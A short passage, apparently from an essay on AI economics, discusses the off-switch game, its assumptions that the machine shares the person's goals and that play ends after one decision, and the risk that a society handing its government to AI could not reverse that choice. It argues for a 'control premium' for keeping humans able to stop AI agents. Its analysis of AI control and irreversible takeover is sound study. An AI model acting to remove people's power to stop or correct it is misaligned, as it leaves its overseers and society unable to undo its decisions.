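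The off-switch game gives some support to handing over a task, because letting the person in its worked example decide makes her worse off when she errs 40 per cent of the time. But the game assumes that the machine wants what she wants, and it ends after one decision. A city that regrets allowing driverless taxis can bring back drivers, but a society that had handed its government to AI might be unable to reverse the choice. Amodei's remark about staying in charge even if that means worse decisions describes a control premium for a whole society. Customers' purchases can't show how large that premium is, because a firm can pay for the power to stop its own agents but not for everyone's power to stop everyone else's.
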